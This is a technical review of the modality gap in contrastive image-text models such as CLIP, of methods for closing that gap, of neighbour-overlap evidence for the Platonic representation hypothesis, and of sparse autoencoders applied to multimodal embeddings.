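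Images and texts are linearly separable if a flat boundary can put all the images on one side and all the texts on the other. In the toy model, the boundary lies where the third number is zero. Schrodi and colleagues found that two coordinates are enough to separate the modalities perfectly in CLIP. The modalities can remain partly separable even when the gap is short. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with a modified loss. The gap shrank to 0.12, but a linear classifier still identified the modality of 74% of the embeddings, where guessing would give 50%. Anyone who reports a closed gap should therefore give both the gap's length and the classifier's accuracy.

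### Why training leaves a gap

An untrained encoder maps very different inputs to similar vectors. *Mind the Gap* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between an untrained image network's outputs for different photographs, and 0.56 for a trained one. This is mostly caused by the nonlinear functions between layers. A layer that has random weights and sets negative numbers to zero will very probably bring two vectors closer in direction, and the effect builds up over many layers. The outputs end up in a narrow cone, and each random initialisation gives a different cone. Two untrained encoders therefore place their outputs in separate regions even if they process the same images.

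To test whether the starting gap explains the final one, the team trained two versions of CLIP on COCO. With the usual initialisation, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other version, they first multiplied the text embeddings by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that brought them close to the image embeddings, and the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. So the starting position affects the size of the final gap, but training produces a gap even when the embeddings start close together.

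Schrodi and colleagues blame the gap between images and text on an information imbalance. A caption usually mentions one or two objects and leaves out most of what the photograph shows. The image encoder can't predict which details the caption will mention, so it can't place the image exactly on its caption. To test this, they trained models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. They kept the pictures the same and changed how many of the attributes the captions mentioned. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete, and with full captions it closed even when it started out large. On 12 million image-text pairs from the web, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

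Mager and colleagues removed both suspected causes at once. They trained two image encoders with identical starting weights on pairs of altered copies of the same digit, so there were no captions and no separate cones. The encoders still moved 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but the distance was only 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. The result fits a milder form of Schrodi's explanation, because random rotations, crops and noise also prevent each encoder from predicting exactly what the other will receive.

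| Training run | Gap at start | Temperature | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on COCO (*Mind the Gap*) | 1.19 | 0.01 | 1.30 |
| CLIP on COCO, text first aligned with images (*Mind the Gap*) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Two image encoders on digits (Mager and colleagues) | About 0 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Two image encoders on digits (Mager and colleagues) | About 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (*Cross the Gap*) | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
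| Fine-tuned CLIP (*Cross the Gap*) | 0.82 | 1 | 0.007 |

Temperature matters because of the pairs that a model ranks wrongly. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.32 with the only competing caption. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for this image is 2.13. If the difference shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002, the loss drops to 0.80, although the ranking is still wrong. At a temperature of 1, the same change lowers the loss only from 0.703 to 0.694. At low temperatures, a model that can't rank every pair correctly can therefore lower its overall loss by making all its scores more alike, even though this raises the loss on the pairs it ranks correctly. *Mind the Gap* supports this with a simulation of six image-text pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched. Moving the modalities together raised the loss at low temperatures, but not without the mismatched pairs.

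A gap is one way to make the scores more alike. In the toy model, the third number takes up 0.36 of each vector's squared length, so an image's scores for the right and the wrong caption differ by 0.64. If the third number were zero and the vectors still had length 1, the scores would differ by 1. A larger gap thus has much the same effect as a higher temperature. This would explain another of Schrodi and colleagues' results: when they fine-tuned a model on shortened captions, the gap grew more if they froze the temperature than if the model could adjust it. But the scores would also differ by 0.64 if the captions' third number were +0.6, like the images', and then there would be no gap. The arithmetic therefore doesn't explain why images and text end up on opposite sides.

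For models that start with separate cones, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, have an answer in two theorems. Let $S_i$ be the sum of the probabilities that all the images in a batch assign to caption $i$. If the images all lie at position $a$ along the gap and the captions at position $b$, a training step moves caption $i$ towards the images by an amount proportional to

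$$(a-b)\,\frac{1-S_i}{2}$$

The caption moves away from the images if $S_i$ is above 1 and towards them if $S_i$ is below 1. Early in training, the captions slightly nearer to the images get more than their share of the probability, so they move away from the images while the others move towards them. The captions and the images each flatten into a layer at right angles to the gap. According to the other theorem, movement along the gap stops if both modalities are flat in this way and every $S_i$ is 1, as it is when the model matches images and captions one to one. Training then aligns the pairs in every other direction but leaves the gap unchanged. The toy model is an example of this final state.

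The first theorem assumes that the two clouds are small compared with the distance between them, and Chowers and colleagues confirmed that this holds for 50 random initialisations of CLIP. The second assumes that every $S_i$ stays at 1, which was roughly true late in a small simulation but not early in it. The theorems explain how a gap can persist through training, but they don't cover the run that began with a gap of 0.04. In Schrodi's digit models, a large starting gap didn't always persist.

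Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that there is no gap at the lowest possible loss, even if each modality is confined to a cone. In their analysis, a gap remains only if images and texts collapse into different lower-dimensional subspaces. Chowers and colleagues call such a collapse neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap, because a gap also survived in simulations that started with equal variance in every direction. They disagree partly because Yi and colleagues describe the minimum of the loss, whereas Chowers and colleagues describe where training stops, which can be at a point where the loss is almost zero but a gap remains.

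*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the contrastive loss in high-dimensional spaces. But the number of dimensions seems to matter little within the usual range, since *Mind the Gap* reports gaps of 0.34 to 0.35 for models with 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. The explanation with the best experimental support is low temperature combined with pairs that the model can't match perfectly. The starting position also affects how large the gap becomes.

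Raising the temperature narrows the gap but makes the model less accurate. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and raised the temperature to 0.7, the gap fell to 0.02. But the model ranked the right caption first for only 49.7% of images, down from 75.8%, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of images, dropped from 51.9% to 15.5%. Their own method, xNCE, swaps some images with their captions before computing the scores, so that some of the wrong partners come from the same modality. The loss then rises if the modalities drift apart. With 1% of the pairs swapped, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.12, the model still ranked the right caption first for 75.8% of images, and ImageNet accuracy rose to 54.0%. With half of the pairs swapped, the gap shrank to 0.05, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 46.3%.

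### Four operations called gap removal

Retraining is expensive, so many researchers instead alter the embeddings of a trained model. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) shows that "gap removal" covers operations with very different effects.

They first computed $v$, the direction along which the combined image and text embeddings vary most. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using CLIP and SigLIP, $v$ accounted for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared length of the gap vector. They found $v$ on one half of the data, without using modality labels, and it still fitted the gap in the other half, so the result goes beyond the trivial fact that any single vector lies along some direction.

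In the table below, $z$ is an embedding of length 1, $m$ is its modality, $\mu_m$ is the mean embedding of that modality, and $\bar\beta_m$ is the modality's average position along $v$.

| Operation | Formula | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | $z'=z-\bar\beta_m v$ | The modality's average position along $v$ |
| Projection | $z'=z-(z\cdot v)\,v$ | Each embedding's own position along $v$ |
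| Projection with renormalisation | $z'=\dfrac{z-(z\cdot v)\,v}{\lVert z-(z\cdot v)\,v\rVert}$ | Position along $v$, then differences in remaining length |
| Full centring | $z'=\dfrac{z-\mu_m}{\lVert z-\mu_m\rVert}$ | The modality's whole mean, then differences in remaining length |

In the toy model, $v$ is (0, 0, 1). A fixed offset and a projection both turn the dog photograph and its caption into (0.8, 0, 0), because every image has the same third number and so does every caption. Renormalising gives (1, 0, 0). Full centring gives (0.71, −0.71, 0) and places the bus pair opposite. The similarity between "dog" and "bus" then becomes −1, whereas the other two operations make it 0.

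Sharma and Saxena compared the operations on three tasks. In zero-shot classification, the model compares an image with the class names and picks the closest. Standard retrieval searches the captions for the one that matches an image, or the images for the one that matches a caption. Its score is the average share of searches that find the match within the top 1, 5 and 10 results. The third task searches a mixed index, which contains both images and texts. Its score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if relevant items appear near the top of the first ten results. The table gives the change from the unaltered embeddings.

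| Operation | Classification accuracy (percentage points) | Standard retrieval (0 to 1) | Mixed index (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Projection | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Projection with renormalisation | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Full centring | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The same operation can therefore harm classification while helping a mixed index. The size of the remaining gap doesn't predict these effects.

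In classification, subtracting a fixed offset from the image changes its score for class name $t_c$ from $x\cdot t_c$ to

$$x\cdot t_c-\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\,(v\cdot t_c)$$

The added term raises or lowers each class's score by an amount that depends on the class but not on the image. If $\bar\beta_{\text{img}}$ is 0.6 and the names "dog" and "cat" lie at −0.55 and −0.60 along $v$, "dog" gains 0.33 and "cat" gains 0.36. At CLIP's temperature, that extra 0.03 for "cat" can easily change the predicted class. Across the classification tests, the offset changed 27% of predictions. Predictions went from right to wrong for 7.8% of all images and from wrong to right for 5.8%, so accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%.

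Renormalising causes part of the damage to retrieval. In the toy example, with the dog photograph as the query, caption A at (0.8, 0.3, −0.52) scores higher than caption B at (0.5, 0.1, −0.86), both in the original space (0.33 to −0.12) and after projection (0.64 to 0.40). Renormalising then stretches both captions back to length 1. B lost more of its length in the projection, so its score rises more, and it now beats A by 0.98 to 0.94. In the real tests, projection with renormalisation lowered the retrieval score from 0.851 to 0.707. Sharma and Saxena recovered 95% of the loss by multiplying each score by a power of the candidate's remaining length after projection, with an exponent derived from the geometry of the embeddings. This is good evidence that discarding the lengths caused the loss, but weaker evidence for their formula, because using one exponent for all models and datasets raised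 the score to 0.841, almost as high as the formula's 0.844.

The mixed index gained most, partly because only an item's partner in the other modality counts as relevant, and items of the query's own modality fill the top places in the unaltered space. The unaltered score in the main mixed-index test was therefore only 0.0002. Projection raised it to 0.216 and full centring to 0.242, while removing a random direction changed nothing. MixBench is closer to ordinary use because it has text queries and its documents contain text, images or both. The score on MixBench rose from 0.454 to 0.661 with projection and to 0.689 with full centring.

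Full centring is the best of the four overall, but it equalises only the means. In 21 of the 23 combinations, the modalities still had different distributions after centring. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings (2026)*, which uses sparse autoencoders, likewise concludes that the difference in means explains most of the gap but not all of the mismatch.

### When removal fails and when it helps

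The class-dependent bonus can make a few classes attract a large share of the predictions. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied this on ten image datasets. They moved images by $-\alpha g$ and class names by $+\alpha g$, so that the two means meet at $\alpha=0.5$. The score becomes

$$x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,(x\cdot g)-\alpha\,(g\cdot t_c)-\alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

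For a given image, only the term $-\alpha\,(g\cdot t_c)$ differs between classes. This term gives the largest bonus to the class names furthest from the images along the gap. Small shifts often improved accuracy, but at $\alpha=0.5$ classes with larger bonuses tended to receive more predictions (average rank correlation 0.74). At the worst setting for each dataset, 33,804 predictions changed from right to wrong, and on average five classes received 67% of these errors.

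The team then subtracted the calculated bonus from the scores. This made predictions less concentrated on every dataset and, in most cases, recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the bonus contributed to the problem. This evidence covers only constant shifts in zero-shot classification. CLIPRefine, which reduces the gap by further training, did not concentrate predictions in the same way.

Full centring avoids much of the problem because subtracting the image mean from every image makes each class's average score exactly zero before renormalisation, so no class has an advantage on average. A fixed offset along $v$ removes only part of each class's average score, and the remainder can favour some classes more than before. The same class-dependent bonus may explain a result in *Mind the Gap*. Widening CLIP's gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of photographs of people given an offensive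 label, such as "thief" or "gorilla", in every racial group, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for white people. The shift changed the balance between labels, so the reduction is little evidence of how well the model interprets the photographs.

If every class name had the same value of $g\cdot t_c$, the bonus would be equal for all of them and no prediction would change. The toy captions meet this condition, but the texts of real models meet it only approximately. Chowers and colleagues therefore adjust the gap vector before using it. They find the main directions along which the texts vary, collect them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and subtract the part of $g$ that lies along them:

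$$g'=g-VV^{\top}g$$

Shifting the text embeddings by $g'$ then leaves the ranking by distance unchanged. This works only if the text embeddings don't use every direction in the space, since otherwise $g'$ is zero.

Closing the gap improves robustness, which Chowers and colleagues define as the probability that small random changes to the embeddings leave the nearest neighbour the same. In the toy model, the squared distance from the dog photograph is 1.44 to its own caption and 2.72 to the bus caption, a margin of 1.28. Moving both captions up by 1.2 closes the gap and reduces the squared distances to 0 and 1.28, so the margin stays the same. But noise affects a squared distance roughly in proportion to the distance. If the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the margin varies by about $4.1\sigma$ with the gap and $2.3\sigma$ without it, so the same noise is less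 likely to reverse the ranking when the gap is closed.

Tests on real models agreed with this. As Chowers and colleagues closed the gap along $g'$, every model they tried became more robust to random noise, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap also reduced the errors from storing embeddings at lower numerical precision. The theory doesn't cover rephrased text, because rephrasing moves embeddings mostly within the space of texts and hardly along the gap. Closing the gap still improved accuracy on rephrased answers to questions about images.

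The gap also affects the clustering of images and texts together. Suppose an algorithm divides the four toy embeddings into two groups to minimise the total squared distance to the group centres. Grouping by subject gives a total of 1.44 and grouping by modality gives 1.28, so the algorithm puts the photographs in one group and the captions in the other. Without the gap, grouping by subject gives a total of 0, so the algorithm would group by subject instead.

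Grassucci and colleagues found the same effect in a model of videos and their captions. Closing the gap with a shift after training raised V-measure, a score for how well clusters match known categories, by 17.5 points, while retrieval hardly changed. They also designed a new training loss that pulls partners together and spreads the pairs out. On COCO, its results can be compared with those of two versions of the ordinary contrastive loss:

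| Training on COCO | Gap | Average similarity of partners | Right partner ranked first (%) | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned temperature | 0.47 | 0.34 | 74.6 | 12.98 |
| Fixed temperature | 0.12 | 0.63 | 73.2 | 12.99 |
| New loss | 0.03 | 0.77 | 70.3 | 23.63 |

Much of the clustering gain on COCO probably comes from effects of the new loss other than the smaller gap, which Grassucci and colleagues credit for the better clusters. Fixing the temperature removed three-quarters of the gap without improving V-measure. The shift experiment is better evidence of the gap's effect because it changes only the gap. Retrieval on COCO fell by 4.3 points, so the paper's claim that retrieval does not suffer is too strong for that dataset.

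### Models with a single backbone

CLIP has a separate encoder for each modality, which suggests that a shared network might remove the gap. Many recent embedding models start from a vision-language model, in which one language model processes both images and text. Jina-Embeddings-v4 and MoCa-3B, for example, build on Qwen2.5-VL, according to *MINER* (2026).

Processing images and text in the same network does not by itself remove the gap between their embeddings. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) tested vision-language models with prompts such as "Summarize the image in one word", which can make a language model produce one embedding for a whole input. Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Tarsier all kept a substantial gap between videos and captions, while the prompt reduced the gap considerably in LLaVA-NeXT. Fine-tuning on text alone then reduced it in the other models.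 These tests used general models with a prompt, so they don't show whether Jina-Embeddings-v4 or MoCa-3B has a gap after its own contrastive training.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) describes a consensus that various multimodal language models have a gap between images and text. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that a projector inevitably produces a gap at the input, and that models remove it if they turn images into codes and look up codes and words in the same table of vectors. However, a shared table doesn't force the vectors for image codes to lie among those for words, and Zeng and colleagues found a clear separation inside unified models that generate image codes.

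### What the size of the gap says about understanding

The gap alone can't show whether a model connects images with the right words. Swapping the two captions in the toy model leaves the gap vector at (0, 0, 1.2) and the modalities perfectly separable, but the model now picks the wrong caption every time. A model that assigned the same vector to every image and every text would have no gap, but it couldn't distinguish a dog from a bus.

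Real models show no simple relation between the gap and performance either. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps did slightly better at retrieval and classification. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better whatever their gap, and once they controlled for such factors, models with smaller gaps performed better. This is a correlation across trained models, and a shift that closes the gap in one of them may lower its accuracy.

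Some of the confusion arises because "modality gap" has more than one meaning. In *TokenSwap* (2026), it means the loss of accuracy when images replace some of the words in a question. This loss was 4.2% for Gemini-3-Flash and up to 47.4% for weaker models such as InternVL2-8B. It directly measures how well a model handles the same content in another form, and does not necessarily correlate with the distance between mean embeddings.

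The distance does show how comparable similarity scores are. With a large gap, a score of 0.3 between a photograph and a caption can indicate a good match, while 0.3 between two photographs may mean little. A constant shift can bring such scores closer together, but if the classes nearest to "dog" differ between text and images, they will still differ after the shift. Schrodi and colleagues ranked the neighbours of each class in both modalities. In both CLIP and SigLIP, the two rankings agreed about as well as random orders would on CIFAR-100 and three sets of 100 ImageNet classes.

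## Comparing which items lie near each other in image and text representations

Schrodi and colleagues compared neighbours within CLIP and SigLIP. The same comparison works for two models that share no space, such as an image model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text. If both place a dog near a wolf and far from a bus, they group these things alike. Some researchers take such agreement as evidence that image and text models are converging on the same representation of the world.

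### Counting shared neighbours

The usual measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. A researcher takes $n$ images with captions, runs the images through one model and the captions through the other, and lists each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each space. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_{\text{img}}(i)\cap S_{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}$$

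Here $S_{\text{img}}(i)$ contains the $k$ items whose images lie nearest to image $i$, and $S_{\text{txt}}(i)$ contains the $k$ items whose captions lie nearest to caption $i$. In the following example, $n$ is 5, $k$ is 2 and we measure nearness by straight-line distance. The image model produces two numbers per item, and the language model produces one.

| Item | Image vector | Caption vector | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Share in both |
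|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | 3 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | (1, 0) | 0 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| Cat | (0, 2) | 2 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | (6, 0) | 8 | tram, wolf | tram, dog | 0.5 |
| Tram | (6, 1) | 9 | bus, wolf | bus, dog | 0.5 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 0.8. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.5 here, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. The order within a list does not count, so the wolf scores 1 even though its nearest image is the dog and its nearest caption is the cat. The bus and the tram each have an animal as a neighbour only because the pool contains no third vehicle.

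The two spaces can have different dimensions because each model only ranks the same five items, and the score never compares an image vector with a text vector. Shifting all the image vectors by the same amount would leave the lists in the table unchanged, so a modality gap need not lower the score. With cosine similarity, however, a shift can change which items are nearest. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that centring and rescaling the vectors raised the score for every pair of models they tested.

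### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under this hypothesis, images and captions are like shadows of the same reality, and better models would recover more of that reality.

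Huh and colleagues' main evidence for images and text came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with one caption each. For each pair of vision and language models, they computed the score at $k=10$ for every combination of layers and kept the highest. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores. The scores reached only 0.16, although chance is about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or major differences.

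They also gave a theoretical argument. Some contrastive models learn vectors whose dot products reflect how much more often two observations $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would predict:

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

If every event had exactly one image and one caption, two images would occur together exactly as often as their captions. An image model and a text model would then have the same table of dot products, up to a constant. But real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

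*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a related theorem for models that learn by predicting one observation's embedding from another's. If both modalities show the same world, and the training pairs in each modality relate the same states of that world, separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation. A reply, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), disputes the proof because of that condition on the pairs. The theorem does not cover ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next token. The training objective seems to matter a lot, since Balestriero and LeCun's encoder aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did.

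### Scores that rise by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures without having more similar representations. Some measures rise with the number of dimensions, even for random vectors. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score expected by chance.

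To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the images, searched all the layer pairs again for the highest score, and repeated this many times. They set $\tau$ to the level that about 5% of these shuffled scores exceed. A real score $s$ then becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if $s$ is below $\tau$.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' complete tables of similarities. After the correction, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while that of the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are neighbours.

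### Larger pools and several captions per image

Even the weaker hypothesis depends on how close a neighbour has to be. An item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, and in such a small pool some may have little in common with the item, like the wolf beside the bus. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries but enlarged the pool of possible neighbours. It used DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

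| Neighbours counted | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With a million items and $k=10$, better language models no longer had clearly higher scores. When $k$ was 1% of the pool, or 10,000 neighbours out of a million, the score stayed stable and better models again tended to score higher.

A larger pool makes agreement harder for any two models, so pairs of models from the same modality serve as a control. As the pool grew to a million, the score at $k=1$ stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. The collapse is therefore specific to comparisons between modalities. New captions of about 500 words raised the image-text scores but did not stop the fall. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbour in the image model may be a car in the same pose,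 while the nearest neighbour in the language model may be a caption about the same make of car.

Koepke and colleagues also tested images and captions that weren't paired one-to-one. Increasing the number of generated captions per image from 1 to 11 cut the score at $k=10$ from 0.110 to 0.008, and increasing the number of generated images per caption from 1 to 12 cut it from 0.119 to 0.012. These drops are weak evidence about the models, because when an image has many captions, each caption's nearest neighbours are mostly other captions of that image, while the image's neighbours are still other images, so the lists can't match. CKA hardly changed on the same vectors, and the team accepts that the drop reflects a limitation of the score.

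They then used ImageNet to compare how the models rank all the distances between items. Agreement between vision and language models reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision models, and lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words raised it little further. The team concludes that the modalities share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. However, when they compared images within single classes, agreement was 77 to 85% of the vision-only level, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models differ mainly in such details.

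### Layers, caption quality and ability

When Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models, the link with ability weakened. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from the older models predicted the newer models' scores worse than a simple average did.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with the image model DINOv3 and correlated the scores with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

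| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| CC3M (short, machine-written) | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia (short, noisy) | 0.46 |
| DOCCI (long, detailed, written by people) | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |

The correlation held even when the DOCCI captions were short, so length alone does not explain it. Clean, informative wording probably helps, although the datasets also contain different images. On DOCCI, the scores also correlated with accuracy on ARC (0.73), which tests science questions, but not significantly with accuracy on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic problems. A high score may therefore be more closely related to factual knowledge than to general ability. All these results use 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, so they concern the same broad groupings and do not contradict the collapse in larger pools.

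Herbst and colleagues also mapped the score across layers. On the Wikipedia pairs, it peaked at 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. Agreement appeared mainly in later layers but never peaked in the final ones, so comparing only final outputs underestimates agreement. About 100 principal components captured most of the agreement, although the language models' vectors had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

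### Correcting for what a caption leaves out

One person may describe a photograph as "a dog asleep" and another as "a red sofa". A language model that is sensitive to such differences will appear to align poorly with the image, even if its average over many captions fits well. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates these effects by using several captions per scene. Let $B$ be the covariance matrix of the variation between scenes, and $W$ that of the variation between captions of the same scene. The reliability of an average of $r$ captions is

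$$A(r)=\frac{\|B\|}{\|B+W/r\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ measures a matrix's overall size. The observed CKA equals the corrected CKA multiplied by the reliability of the text and that of the images.

On 3,200 photographs from COCO, the image factor is 1 because each scene has only one photograph. MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, had a raw CKA of 0.517 with DINOv2 and a reliability of 0.796, which gives a corrected value of 0.65. Pythia-6.9B, a language model about 300 times larger, had a lower raw CKA of 0.407, but its reliability was also lower, at 0.606, so its corrected value is 0.67. MiniLM's large lead in raw CKA came from treating different captions more consistently.

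Kutlu tested the method by using two captions to predict the CKA for averages of more captions. On 5,000 video clips, the average error was at most 0.004. On COCO it was at most 0.014, but that estimate was too uncertain to pass the test he had set in advance. The correction estimates alignment with the average human caption, which may omit much of the scene, so it cannot recover details that everyone leaves out.

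Averaging the captions for each scene into one vector also raises the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For Pythia-6.9B on COCO, the score rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with the average of five. Adding the extra captions to the pool as separate items lowers the score.

### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why models might agree on neighbours but not on distances. In their account, every item has a small set of attributes, such as "animal" and "four-legged" for a dog, and each model represents the item as a weighted sum of attribute directions plus noise. If those directions are nearly at right angles, the dot product of two items is roughly what you get by multiplying their weights for each shared attribute and adding the results. A dog and a wolf share many attributes, so they are close in any model with little noise, but how close depends on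 the weights, which differ between models.

The team tested this with 30 sets of representations of COCO images and captions. They used sparse autoencoders to extract attribute-like features, which usually gave higher mutual nearest-neighbour scores between modalities than the original vectors. In a separate test on text models, common words had more similar neighbours than rare ones, as the account predicts if more training data means less noise. The results fit the account but do not prove that shared attributes cause the agreement, because extracting sparse features may also remove noise specific to each model. The largest models tested had only 4 billion parameters.

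### Agreement without a connection

The best-supported claim is that separately trained image and text models group many of the same things together. This agreement holds up against shuffled controls and, for broad neighbourhoods, in pools of a million items. The much stronger claim that the models are converging on one representation has less support. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible kinds of agreement in a hierarchy, with this convergence hypothesis at the top and its main evidence, neighbour overlap, near the bottom. The link between this agreement and model ability depends on the captions, the benchmark and the size of the neighbourhood.

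*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that some of the overlap may be spurious correlation, and calls for an analysis based on what representations do in a task. Neighbour lists cannot provide that analysis. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA exchange no vectors, so neither model uses the overlap between them when it computes. Multiplying every caption vector in the five-item example by −1 would leave all the neighbour lists unchanged, but a network that had learned to treat 8 as "bus" would now receive −8. Similar neighbourhoods may make it easier to train a projector from an image encoder to a frozen language model, but the projector still has to learn the mapping.

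On COCO and DOCCI, Herbst and colleagues found that CLIP and SigLIP 2, which are trained to connect images and text, scored lower than pairs of separately trained image and text models. Those pairs scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. CLIP can still compare a photograph directly with a caption, while the separately trained models need an additional mapping to do this.

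## Breaking embeddings into concepts

Neighbour lists show which items a model groups together, but not what those items have in common. Two photographs may be close because both show dogs, both show snow, or both are black and white. Researchers separate such properties by writing each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions, each ideally representing one property.

Suppose a space with two dimensions has three directions of length 1: "dog" at (1, 0), "snow" at (0.6, 0.8) and "beach" at (−0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a dog in the snow has the embedding (1.1, 0.8), which is a sum of two of them:

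$$(1.1,\;0.8)=0.5\,(1,\;0)+1.0\,(0.6,\;0.8)$$

However, 1.7 times "dog" plus 1.0 times "beach" gives the same vector. A perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the decomposition is correct.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its set of directions, called the dictionary, from the embeddings themselves. This report calls each learned direction a feature, because it may not match any concept that a person would recognise. The inputs are embeddings of many images and texts from one model, usually scaled to length 1. For an embedding $x$, the SAE computes

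$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. The TopK rule keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a list of activations $z$. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its activation and adds up the results, and $b$ is a learned offset. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, train one SAE on both modalities by minimising the total reconstruction error for images and their captions:

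$$\mathcal{L}=\|x_{\text{img}}-\hat{x}_{\text{img}}\|^2+\|x_{\text{txt}}-\hat{x}_{\text{txt}}\|^2$$

Nothing in this loss requires an image and its caption to activate the same features.

The encoder is fast because it computes all the scores in one step, but it can't find the best weights for every input. In the toy space, scoring "dog" as $x_1-0.75x_2$ and "snow" as $1.25x_2$ gives the snowy photograph the correct weights of 0.5 and 1.0. But the encoder also gives "snow" a score of 1.0 for a pure beach photograph at (−0.6, 0.8).

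Many researchers use BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so a busy street scene can use more features than a blank wall. Some features may stop activating during training. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a common remedy, an extra loss that trains inactive features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

### Choosing the sparsity and the dictionary size

A larger $K$ improves the reconstruction but makes each description longer and its features less specific. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's image vectors for ImageNet. In one series, the SAE captured 31% of the variance with $K=1$, 67% with $K=20$ and 75% with $K=50$. They chose $K=20$.

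To compare dictionary sizes, researchers scored each feature by how similar its activating images are according to a separate image model, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. People judging which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing agreed with this score 79% of the time. In one type of SAE on CLIP's final embeddings, the average score was 0.16 when the dictionary had as many features as the embedding has dimensions, 0.23 with four times as many and 0.13 with 64 times as many. CLIP's own neurons averaged about 0.01.

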